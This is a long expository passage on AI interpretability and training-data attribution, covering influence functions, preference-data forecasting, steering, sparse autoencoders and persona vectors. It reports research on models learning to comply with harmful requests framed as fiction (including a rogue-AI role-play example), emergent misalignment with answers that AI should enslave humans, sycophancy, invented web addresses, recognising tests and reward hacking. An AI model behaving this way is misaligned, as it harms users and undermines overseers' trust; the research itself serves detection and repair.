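Sutter and colleagues also showed this in experiments. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Ana and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a coat to", where the answer is "Ana". Using flexible maps, they matched an algorithm for this task to language models whose weights were still random, with an interchange score of 100%. Those models had learned nothing, so they couldn't have been using the algorithm. The researchers also found matches in the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task.

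In a task about whether pairs of objects match, other researchers had found that a network's first layer was the easiest to map onto the algorithms they tried. That difference between layers also disappeared with more flexible maps.

### Ways to rule explanations out

The simplest response is to restrict the maps. With linear maps, the proof no longer applies, and a match is better evidence about the network. However, there is growing evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss those. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because researchers have no principled rule for balancing a map's complexity against how well it matches.

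As a control, researchers can test an explanation on a network with randomised weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did with heat maps. If an algorithm matches the random network as well as the trained one, the match isn't evidence of anything the trained network learned. Sutter and colleagues found that, as training went on, simpler maps between the algorithm and the network were enough for a perfect match. The simplicity of the map needed may therefore indicate how far a network uses an algorithm.

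Nearly every explanation of a large model is partial, but causal abstraction requires an explanation to match the model exactly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this makes incomplete or imperfect explanations hard to assess. Researchers have proposed measuring how far the algorithm's state is from the right one, but it isn't obvious how to measure distance when the states are symbols. If the state should be "Texas", for instance, it is unclear whether "California" is a smaller error than "rabbit".

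An explanation should also predict what the model will do with new inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire studies, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the choice of texts matters a great deal, because people want explanations mainly to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen. The post suggests that an explanation should, at a minimum, tell people more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would. It also suggests testing explanations on unusual material, such as nonsense text, attempts to get past safeguards, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt.

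Some explanations have already met a version of this standard. Gao and colleagues used a circuit to correctly predict that their network would misjudge long nested lists. But many of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's descriptions of single weights worked only on the text used to write them.

More than one explanation can fit a network's predictions, because different algorithms can give the same output for every input. According to Méloux and colleagues, researchers could accept any explanation that lets them predict or control the network, even if others would do equally well. If they want to understand how the network works, they need stricter criteria or several kinds of evidence that support the same explanation.

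### Could people follow a correct explanation?

An explanation might be complete and correct but still mean nothing to its readers. Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand, probably in the near future. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. A November 2026 edition of Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* reports his view from a book excerpt in MIT Technology Review. Krenn thinks that tools, possibly AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

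A study of chess gives some reason for optimism. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting concepts from AlphaZero that human players may not have known. They gave four top grandmasters puzzles made from positions that illustrated each concept, and all four became better at solving the puzzles.

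The researchers conclude that some of AlphaZero's knowledge goes beyond what people knew about chess but not beyond what they can learn. This is evidence that people can learn at least some of what a superhuman system knows. But the experiment included only four players, all among the best in the world. It also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because it covers only concepts the researchers had managed to extract and turn into puzzles.

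Been Kim, one of the researchers, borrowed the idea of a "zone of proximal development" from teaching. It means what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. The grandmasters learned from chess positions, without verbal explanations. Their comments suggested that they understood some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, but Newsroom America notes that it is hard to tell how fully they understood them. Science also has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle, and scientists would probably be dissatisfied with a method they could use but couldn't fully explain to their colleagues.

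Learning from a network is also different from explaining it. A grandmaster who learns to find AlphaZero's move may find it through different reasoning, so a better puzzle score doesn't show that the player understands what caused the network to choose that move.

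## Can an unwanted behaviour be traced to the training data behind it?

A developer who can't explain how a network does something can still try to find out which training examples taught it to. Researchers call this training-data attribution because it divides credit among training examples rather than among parts of the input.

Tracing a behaviour to a training example means asking what the model would do if its developers had left that example out. They could find out by removing the example, training again and comparing the two models. Testing every example this way would take a whole training run for each one, or 259,922 runs for Dolci, a public data set for one late stage of training. One run per example might not be enough, because a single example usually changes a large model less than a new random seed does.

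### An estimate without retraining

Koh and Liang, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), adapted an old statistical method that estimates the answer from the finished model. Suppose the weights θ̂ give the lowest average loss over n training examples. If training had left out the example z, the weights would have differed by about

Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

L(z, θ̂) is the model's loss on z, and ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of that loss, with one number for each weight. H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each number in the gradient of the average loss changes as each weight changes, so it measures how sharply the average loss curves. The formula uses its inverse, H⁻¹, which makes the estimated change larger in directions where the average loss is nearly flat.

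To estimate the effect on a particular behaviour, researchers choose a test case q that shows the behaviour. The loss on q would change by about ∇L(q, θ̂) · Δθ, where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers pair by pair and adding the results.

Consider a model with one weight, θ, which outputs θ whatever the input. Its three training targets are 1, 2 and 9, and the loss on each is the squared error. The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 4. For the target 9 the gradient is 2 × (4 − 9) = −10, and H is 2, so the formula gives

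Δθ ≈ ⅓ × ½ × (−10) = −1.67.

Without the 9, the mean is 1.5. The true change is therefore −2.5, half as large again as the estimate.

The estimate is too small because H describes the curvature with all three examples present. Without the 9, only two examples contribute to the curvature, so the weight moves further. This error is negligible when researchers remove one example in a million, but it matters when they remove a large share of the data. Leaving out both the 1 and the 2 moves the prediction from 4 to 9, a change of 5, while their separate estimates add up to only 1.67.

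An estimate can even have the wrong sign. If the test case's target is 3, the model's prediction of 4 gives a loss of 1 and a gradient of 2. The formula then estimates that leaving out the 9 would lower the loss by 3.33, which is impossible because a squared error can't be negative. Leaving out the 9 would actually move the prediction past the target, from 4 to 1.5, and raise the loss to 2.25.

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to use a rough approximation. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss and that retraining would end close to the same place, but neither is guaranteed for a real network. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *DEBUGLM* that the estimates can become unstable when a model is trained in several stages with different data and goals, as current language models are.

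### Removing the examples that get the blame

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee checked such methods by retraining a language model. They used Olmo 3 7B, from the research institute Ai2, which publishes its models' training data. Starting from a version that Ai2 had not yet trained as an assistant, they trained it on about 25,000 example conversations. They then chose seven behaviours to trace, including heavy use of bold type, presenting both sides of an argument, and telling users that their feelings are valid.

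Each method ranked the conversations by how much they seemed to contribute to a behaviour. The methods included a small classifier that reads activations, a language model that judges the text of each conversation, and EK-FAC, a version of influence functions with an approximate Hessian. Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% or 25% of conversations, retrained the model, and compared it with one retrained after removing the same number at random.

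For most of the behaviours, no method did better than removing conversations at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the conversations contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but the model produced it just as often when trained without the 10% of conversations that a method ranked as most responsible. Even deleting every bold marker from the training text didn't reduce the share of answers that used bold.

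Refusing harmful requests was the exception. The conversations that the classifier or the judge ranked highest were a cause of this behaviour, since removing them made the model refuse less. A model trained only on coding problems didn't learn to refuse at all, but adding these conversations to its training made it start refusing.

Rosser and Lee also ran a test with a known answer. They mixed 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. A model trained on the mix misbehaved in 18.7% of its answers to unrelated questions. They then used each method to choose 6,000 conversations to remove. Random removal brought the rate down to 13.9%, EK-FAC to 12.2%, the classifier to 2.7% and the judge to 0%. EK-FAC's influence estimates did only slightly better than chance here, although it was the most expensive method they tried.

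Not all of the failures on ordinary behaviours count against the methods. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the behaviours to some degree, so perhaps no small group of conversations was responsible for them. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already picked up the habits of an assistant from earlier training and that almost any conversation would bring them out. As with the pair of switches where either one is enough, removing any one example would then change nothing, even though the examples together produce the behaviour.

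This was a small-scale imitation of real training that used about 1% of the data and changed only a small add-on to the model's weights. The resulting model gave a usable assistant's answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for Ai2's published model. A full training run might leave behaviours that are easier to trace.

### Forecasting what preferences will teach

Dolci is used in a later stage called preference training. Each example has a prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The examples don't include the reason one answer is better, so the model may learn the intended reason or anything else that preferred answers tend to have in common.

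Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, try to predict what a model will learn from such data before training. Their company, Goodfire, calls the method predictive data debugging. They run the model on every example and use a sparse autoencoder to record which features are active in each answer. They sort the features into 814 groups that tend to be active together. They also sort the examples into 512 topics by what the two answers are about, ignoring which one was preferred.

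For each topic, the researchers measure how much more often a group of features appears in preferred answers than in rejected ones. They subtract the corresponding difference in the rest of the data, which removes general effects such as preferred answers being longer. They also split the data in half and keep only differences that have the same sign in both halves.

Suppose features for refusing appear in 20% of preferred answers and 60% of rejected ones when the topic is crime fiction, but in 30% and 35% elsewhere. Subtracting the rejected rate from the preferred rate gives −40 points for crime fiction and −5 elsewhere, a difference of −35 points. The forecast is that preference training will make the model refuse less often when a request involves crime fiction.

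Bhalla and colleagues tested their forecasts by training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and comparing its answers before and after training. The forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed (R² = 0.9), but only 58% for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt. Many of these kinds of prompt make up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

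The 90% is less surprising given that preference training is designed to make a model's answers more like the preferred ones, and that the researchers used the same features to make the forecasts and to score them. A behaviour that the features don't capture would be missing from both the forecasts and the scores. The method is still useful, because nobody could read 260,000 pairs of answers to find the differences that matter, and it finds many of them without a training run.

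Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, had similar success with a different method on Olmo 3 7B itself. They compared the model's activations on preferred and rejected answers to predict how preference training would change the values it expresses. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.741, where 1 means a perfect match in order. They also found that safety-related values became weaker during preference training.

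### Harmful requests presented as fiction

One of Goodfire's forecasts concerned the same loss of safety. Dolci contains examples that reward a model for complying with harmful requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes one in which the user invents a world without ethics, casts the model as a rogue AI and asks it to find a drug dealer there. The preferred answer goes along with the request, and the rejected answer is a refusal.

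The trained model behaved as these examples suggest. Before preference training, the model refused to help with a thriller in which a character illegally converts a handgun to fire automatically, but afterwards it tried to comply.

Bhalla and colleagues tried several repairs. For the simplest, they scored every answer for refusal, using a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. They then removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer scored furthest above the preferred one (about 13,000 pairs in Dolci) and trained on the rest.

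Another repair, reward shaping, keeps all the examples but changes the loss. Ordinary preference training of this kind lowers

−log σ(βΔ),

where Δ measures how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = ½. Reward shaping lowers

−log σ(βΔ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻))

instead. Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the refusal scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and λ is a negative number that the developer chooses.

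The pressure to raise Δ is proportional to 1 minus σ, so at the start of ordinary training it is 0.5 for every example. If λ is −2, the pressure drops to 0.12 when the preferred answer scores 1 lower for refusal than the rejected one, and rises to 0.88 when it scores 1 higher. The model therefore learns little from examples that reward compliance and more from those that reward refusal.

The table shows results for four models. The first percentage in each cell is the share of harmful requests the model answered harmfully, averaged over several tests, and the second is the share of harmless requests it refused. Tulu 3 70B used its own preference data set.

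| Model | Before preference training | After ordinary preference training | After removing 5% of examples | After reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 11.2% | 21.7% / 1.2% | 15.6% / 4.0% | 4.0% / 15.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% / 10.4% | 13.2% / 2.0% | 5.8% / 6.8% | 1.4% / 19.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 10.0% | 14.3% / 0.0% | 5.1% / 2.4% | 3.4% / 3.6% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% / 11.6% | 19.7% / 2.4% | 5.0% / 6.0% | 0.3% / 14.4% |

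Ordinary preference training made all four models more willing to comply with both harmful and harmless requests. The increase in compliance with harmful requests was small for Olmo 3 7B and much larger for Tulu 3 70B. With 5% of the examples removed, preference training improved every model on both measures, although Llama's improvement on harmful requests was tiny. Reward shaping reduced harmful answers the most, but three of the models then refused more harmless requests than they had before preference training.

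The repairs did little harm to general ability. Olmo 3 7B's average accuracy on other tests rose from 54.1% before preference training to 62.9% after it. It was 63.3% with the examples removed and 64.0% with reward shaping. Where Bhalla and colleagues tried several settings, they report the best result, so these figures are somewhat favourable.

They removed the suspected examples and trained again, so they answered the counterfactual question for those 13,000 pairs as a group. Rosser and Lee's result makes this finding more convincing, because refusal was the only behaviour for which targeted removal clearly worked better than random removal. But neither study shows how much any single example contributed.

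### A behaviour nobody had thought to test for

The method also found a group of requests in Dolci for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The preferred answers describe the scene vividly, while the rejected ones are polite refusals. Developers routinely test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but they would be unlikely to test for this pattern. Ai2 describes the effect as a change in Olmo, but Bhalla and colleagues measured it in Llama 3.1 8B trained on Olmo's data.

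They found several other unintended lessons in the same data. Sycophancy, the fault that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update, hardly changed on general tests, but the model began praising people who asked confused or pseudo-profound questions about physics. It also gave many more web addresses in answers about sensitive topics, most of which didn't exist. It became better at recognising well-known tests from a description, which could make its scores on them less trustworthy.

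| Behaviour, measured on 100 prompts | Before preference training | After | After the most successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses that don't work | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Naming a test from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Praise for people asking about physics (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Typical elements of the fish stories (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

These repairs mostly failed, and only the reduction in false web addresses was statistically significant. Removing the whole group of fish stories, 0.3% of the data, left the score at 3.91, slightly higher than with no repair. So the forecast was right about what would increase, but the examples it flagged were not necessary for the increase.

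Bhalla and colleagues found a larger group of such stories in the data from an earlier stage of training. They suggest that the model already had the tendency, and that other preference examples, perhaps ones rewarding fan fiction in general, strengthened it. This resembles Rosser and Lee's explanation for the behaviours they couldn't remove. Neither team has tested its explanation by removing the relevant data from every earlier stage.

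Tracing works much better when researchers have planted the cause themselves. Bhalla and colleagues rewrote about 5% of the examples in two stages of training so that the answers mentioned goblins. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers, even on unrelated subjects, and each of the four repairs they tried made this much rarer. A planted habit has a distinctive source and no earlier history in the model, whereas a habit that arises by accident may well have such a history.

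### Tracing a fault to a data source

Developers often decide whether to keep or drop a whole data source rather than a single example. Mo and colleagues therefore tagged each data set and trained a model to name the right tag after its answer when a developer asks. With five data sets and two stages of training, a model built on Llama 3 8B named the correct source for 95.9% of new questions.

A small classifier that had no part in producing the answers scored 98.0%, so the task can be done by recognising the kind of question and answer in each data set. The tag may well be correct, but it doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without that data set. Mo and colleagues reply that their model kept working when they reduced the answers to single letters, while the outside methods did not. That shows the model has stored more than a style of writing, but it doesn't test what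 the model would do without the data.

The developers in *No Second Run* also traced faults in their model to sources of training data. Six pipelines with more than 30 processing stages had turned web pages, documents and code into 1,053 data sets. When a model's outputs showed an odd pattern, AI agents looked for the data set or processing stage that might have produced it. *No Second Run* reports that one cause was a lack of variety in synthetic text written by other models.

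The agents picked a part of the pipeline that might be causing the odd behaviour, investigated only that part, and checked whether the behaviour disappeared after a fix. Developers can easily rerun one processing stage even when they can't repeat the training. The agents also recorded the causes they had ruled out, because otherwise one team may spend weeks on a question that another team has already answered.

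If the oddity goes away, the suspected stage was probably a cause. This is weaker evidence than an ablation, because the developers were changing other things too. But they can still act on it, since a faulty stage would keep producing bad data even after they deleted the examples they knew about.

### What the data leaves unexplained

Tracing a behaviour to data answers the second "why" question, why training gave the model a tendency, but doesn't explain how the network carries it out. The Dolci examples, for instance, explain why a model accepts a harmful request presented as fiction, but not which activations represent the fiction or how they prevent a refusal. Networks can learn different methods from the same data, as the Transformers that learned to add on a circle did, so even a complete list of the responsible examples wouldn't determine the mechanism. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*,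 a longer account of the study by Sun and colleagues, says it is still unclear how data changes a model's values, even though researchers can attribute the changes to data and retrain without it.

All of this requires access to the training data. Ai2 publishes the individual preferred and rejected answers, copies of its models from several points in training, and the instructions for repeating each stage. Leon Bergen, one of the Goodfire researchers, told Ai2 that these materials let the team change one component and measure the effect, instead of guessing which part of the pipeline was responsible.

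Most developers publish much less. According to *Fixing It in Post*, a comparison of two open data sets, the public can't get most of the data used in the later training of leading models, even for many models whose weights anyone can download. Companies can still search their own data for the source of a fault. But if outside researchers found that a commercial chatbot complied with harmful requests framed as part of a novel, they couldn't check whether its training had rewarded answers like the ones in Dolci.

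## Does knowing a cause lead to a better model?

Developers can often change a model's behaviour without knowing its cause, by rewriting the prompt or training on a few more examples. Critics of deep learning usually assume that knowing the cause would let developers improve the model, but it helps only if it leads to a change they wouldn't otherwise have made, or lets them make the change better.

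In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability research by roughly this standard. They call a study actionable if its findings about a model lead people to make decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, towards a goal outside interpretability such as better performance or safety. They rate studies on two scales. Concreteness is how precise a study's recommendations are, from a vague remark that it "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how well researchers have tested whether following them helps.

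A study can rate low on both scales and still be useful. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2021 study that described some Transformer layers as a kind of memory, in which patterns in the input retrieve stored information. It recommended no particular action, but it led other researchers to methods for editing the facts in a model, which rate highly on both scales. Orgad and colleagues therefore don't ask every study to be immediately actionable.

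### How much have explanations influenced developers?

Orgad and colleagues think interpretability research has had too little practical effect. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues also write that most citations of interpretability papers don't credit those papers with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. The papers may still have led to changes that the citations don't mention.

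The claim rests on *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), which traced citations among 185,384 papers on language technology and surveyed 138 people in the field. By an automatic measure of influence, 28 of the 50 most-cited papers from outside interpretability were not highly influenced by any interpretability paper. Of 456 outside papers that the ten most-cited interpretability papers had highly influenced, more than a third proposed new methods, so the research does sometimes lead people to build things.

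Most survey respondents thought that recent progress would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. Among five areas of research, respondents considered it least useful for engineering large language models, where 31% said it was not important.

Mosbach and colleagues count any study that tries to improve understanding of a model's behaviour or inner workings. Their examples of influence include data sets for measuring stereotypes, which test only a model's behaviour. Their figures therefore probably overstate how much developers have used research on internal causes.

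Such research has plausibly changed at least one design. Induction heads are parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, which helps the model pick up patterns from its prompt. Orgad and colleagues say that older state-space models, a rival to the Transformer, had no such mechanism, and that this finding directly influenced the design of Mamba, a newer state-space model. Nobody can check whether Mamba's designers would have reached the same design by trial and error.

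### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

Developers may want to correct a single fact in a model, for instance because it is out of date. It seems obvious that they should find where the model stores the fact and change the weights there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) on GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion weights.

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching used to locate facts in a model. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a 92.3% probability of coming next after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.1%. The method then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns.

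They then used ROME, a method that edits the weights of one layer, to make the model give a chosen false answer. An edit's score is the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. For example, an edit that raises the probability from 2% to 90% scores 0.88/0.98, or about 90%.

Across 652 facts, edits did not work best in the layers that restore most of a fact in tracing, as they should if tracing shows where to edit. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The edited layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

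These percentages make tracing look slightly worse than it is. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation in its scores probably comes from failures at the last layer, which leaves little for tracing to predict. But the high scores support the main conclusion, because they include edits to layers where tracing had shown little sign of the fact.

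The location of a cause doesn't determine the best place to override it. Suppose a model outputs a + b, where a is 1 because an early layer stores a fact there, and b comes from a later layer and is normally 0. Tracing correctly attributes the whole output to a. But a developer who wants the output to be 5 can either change a to 5 or leave a alone and change b to 4.

Hase and colleagues also tried four variants of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The tracing results were related to success in only one variant, which they had designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Even in that variant, developers would have done better to ignore the tracing and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

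Tracing may still be right about where facts are stored, and the research behind ROME was still useful. ROME's designers started from the idea that certain layers work like a memory, and used average tracing results to choose which layer to edit. As with batch normalisation, a theory of the mechanism helped researchers find a method that works, although part of their reasoning did not hold up.

### Steering a model or simply asking it

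Steering means changing a model's activations to control what it writes, as Anthropic's researchers did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. But a user can also get a model to mention the bridge simply by asking.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares steering with such ordinary methods. The researchers used two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. For each layer, they tried to make the model include each of 500 concepts in its answers to unrelated instructions.

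Another language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, so a method can't score well by inserting the bridge into nonsense.

One of the simplest steering methods is the difference in means. Researchers average a layer's activations over texts that contain a concept, then subtract the average over texts that don't. If the averages are (0.2, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.1), the result is the direction (0, 0.8). Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations pushes the model towards the concept. Steering with a sparse autoencoder also adds a direction, but the autoencoder learns it without labels for the concept.

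Prompting beat every other method at steering, and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the wanted behaviour) came second. Only one internal method came close to them, a method Wu and colleagues had designed that learns its direction from labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders did worse than the difference in means, both at steering and at detecting whether a text contained a concept.

Prompting had an advantage, since developers had already trained these models to follow instructions. It also has weaknesses that the benchmark doesn't measure, such as that users can sometimes get a model to ignore its instructions. Still, the result shows why researchers need to compare internal methods with ordinary ones. Orgad and colleagues complain that the field often grades "on a curve", comparing interpretability methods only with each other.

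*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly reverses the finding about sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the autoencoders did badly because researchers had picked and labelled the features poorly. The existing labels came from language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users add to their posts on the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange. They ran Gemma 2 on these posts and matched a feature to a tag if it was active in most posts with that tag and in few others. They then discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output and kept the 50 best matches.

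With these features, steering came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. It still did worse than prompting. The method also worked in a layer the researchers had not used while developing it.

The comparison favours the autoencoder somewhat. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features that looked most promising, so a developer who wants to steer towards another concept may find no good feature for it. They also took the LoRA score from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Their method needs labelled examples, although finding concepts without labels was one of the main attractions of sparse autoencoders. But the study suggests that a more accurate account of what a feature does can give developers better control of the model.

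### When a simple detector works better

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2025 that the autoencoders did worse than linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, with weights chosen to separate labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts.

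The team was especially interested in prompts unlike the ones used to build the detectors. The detector made from understandable features did not do well on these prompts, though it might have been expected to, because people can check that it relies on harmfulness and not on an accidental pattern. Probes also took little compute. Because of these results and related work, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

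One reason may be that a probe can use any information in the activations, while a sparse autoencoder keeps only what helps reconstruct them well from a few features. The reconstruction may leave out details that matter for the task. A linear probe doesn't explain the model, though, because the model may not use the information that the probe finds.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. Sparse autoencoders at first seemed promising for finding accidental patterns in data and for spotting poor-quality data sets, but simpler methods did about as well. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, an informal account of the research, the team says they repeatedly found an encouraging result, looked hard for a strong ordinary method to compare it with, and saw the advantage disappear. They had wanted the autoencoders to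 do better, which makes their negative result more convincing.

These results count against one tool on particular tasks. They don't show that knowing a cause is useless, because a feature that helps detect harmful prompts may not cause anything the model does.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

The best evidence that looking inside a model can help comes from a fault that surprised researchers. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. The examples contained nothing else objectionable, yet the fine-tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice when asked about unrelated subjects. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of open-ended questions, while the original GPT-4o never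 did.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained another copy on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. This copy did not become broadly misaligned, so the insecure code was not enough by itself, and the context also mattered. The researchers learned this from the training data and the outputs, without looking inside the model.

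Their experiment did not explain why training on bad code changes a model's answers about other things. OpenAI researchers proposed an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such training, and found several features that had become more active. The most important was normally active in text quoting morally questionable characters, so they called it a "toxic persona" feature. On this account, training on insecure code strengthens something like a character the model learned from its original training text, and that character behaves badly on many subjects.

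To test this, the researchers amplified the feature in the original GPT-4o, which made it give misaligned answers, and suppressed it in misaligned models, which made such answers less common. The feature can therefore cause the behaviour, and it contributes to it in the misaligned models. This is a better explanation than a list of bad training examples because it also shows why very different kinds of bad example can have the same effect.

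They also found that training the misaligned model on just 120 examples of secure code brought its rate of misaligned answers back to zero. This was ordinary fine-tuning and didn't use the feature. A developer who knew only that training on insecure code had caused the misalignment might well have tried secure code next. The feature does explain why a few examples on one subject could fix the model's behaviour on others.

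### Flagging data before training

Internal measurements have a clearer advantage when they reveal a problem before training begins. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) describes a way to do this for traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The researchers prompted a model to show a trait and then to avoid it, averaged its activations over each set of answers, and subtracted one average from the other. *AxBench* also uses a difference in means, but for topics instead of character traits.

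To judge a new data set, they compared how far its answers and the model's own answers to the same prompts lie along the trait's direction. Suppose the direction represents sycophancy, and the data set's answers average 0.7 along it while the model's own average 0.2. Training on the data will tend to push the model towards 0.7, so the difference of 0.5 suggests that it will become more sycophantic.

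These differences predicted fairly well how much a trait would increase after training on a data set. The method also flagged single examples in a large collection of real conversations, and training on those strengthened the trait more than training on random ones did. Some of the flagged examples looked harmless to people and to a language model that judged their text. For instance, romantic role play scored highly for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions for making things up.

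The researchers could also use the direction to prevent the change. If training pulls the activations from 0.2 to 0.7, they can add 0.5 along the trait's direction during training. The model can then fit the data without adjusting its weights to produce that shift. They remove the addition after training. This method limited the growth of unwanted traits and did little harm to general ability. It uses causal knowledge because it requires knowing which direction to add.

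The main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion weights. A judge that reads the text is sometimes the better filter, as in Rosser and Lee's test with risky financial advice. Goodfire's related method, predictive data debugging, also had mixed results.

In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire also studied agents that earn a reward by cheating instead of doing the task. The company found a clear signal in the activations when this happens, and built probes that detect it in real time. The signal may not cause the cheating, and detecting the cheating doesn't prevent it. But a developer could use such a probe to discard the attempts in which an agent cheated, so that training doesn't reward them.

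The methods in these successful cases use very little knowledge of how the model works. A persona vector is a single direction and a probe is a single weighted sum, and neither explains how the network computes the trait or turns it into words. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, argues that developers should now improve models "from the inside" because making them larger is reaching its limits. The number of papers shows that researchers have proposed many uses for internal methods, but not how often these methods beat ordinary ones or how much understanding they require.

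### Useful tasks or full understanding?

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has stopped aiming for complete explanations and calls its approach pragmatic interpretability. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the team now judges its methods on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for problems that matter for safety.

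Nanda drew on Anthropic's study of a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when it was being tested. A developer needs to know how such a model behaves when it doesn't treat a situation as a test. Simple steering, which changes the model's activations, was more effective for studying this than more complex methods. Nanda thinks a technique is worth using if it helps with a task like this, however simple the technique is.

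Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the research on networks with few connections, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares it to using a debugger, which lets programmers inspect a whole program as it runs. Without one, they can look for a fault by adding lines that print a few values, running the program and guessing again. A debugger often helps them discover wrong assumptions they hadn't noticed. Gao thinks a full account of a network would help most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, for example if a model is hiding its aims.

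Gao also argues that developers who fix a fault without knowing why the fix works can't tell when it will stop working. Since later AI systems will probably differ a great deal from today's, he wants knowledge that carries over to them, or at least lets developers know before a safety method fails. The editing and steering studies provide little evidence for or against this argument, because they measured immediate results on existing models.

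Gao also disputes the idea that only practical tasks give researchers clear feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from their explanation, or disable everything outside a proposed circuit, and measure how much worse the model gets. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones, but he sees progress. In 2022, a circuit for one simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His own team has explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, though in networks trained specially to be easy to understand.

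A commenter on the essay argues that no one could fully understand an AI system, because it contains more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Even a reliable answer to one question would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the network. Networks can also compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes experiments harder to interpret. If supporters of the ambitious programme only want answers that are better supported than today's, the commenter sees little difference between it and the pragmatic one.

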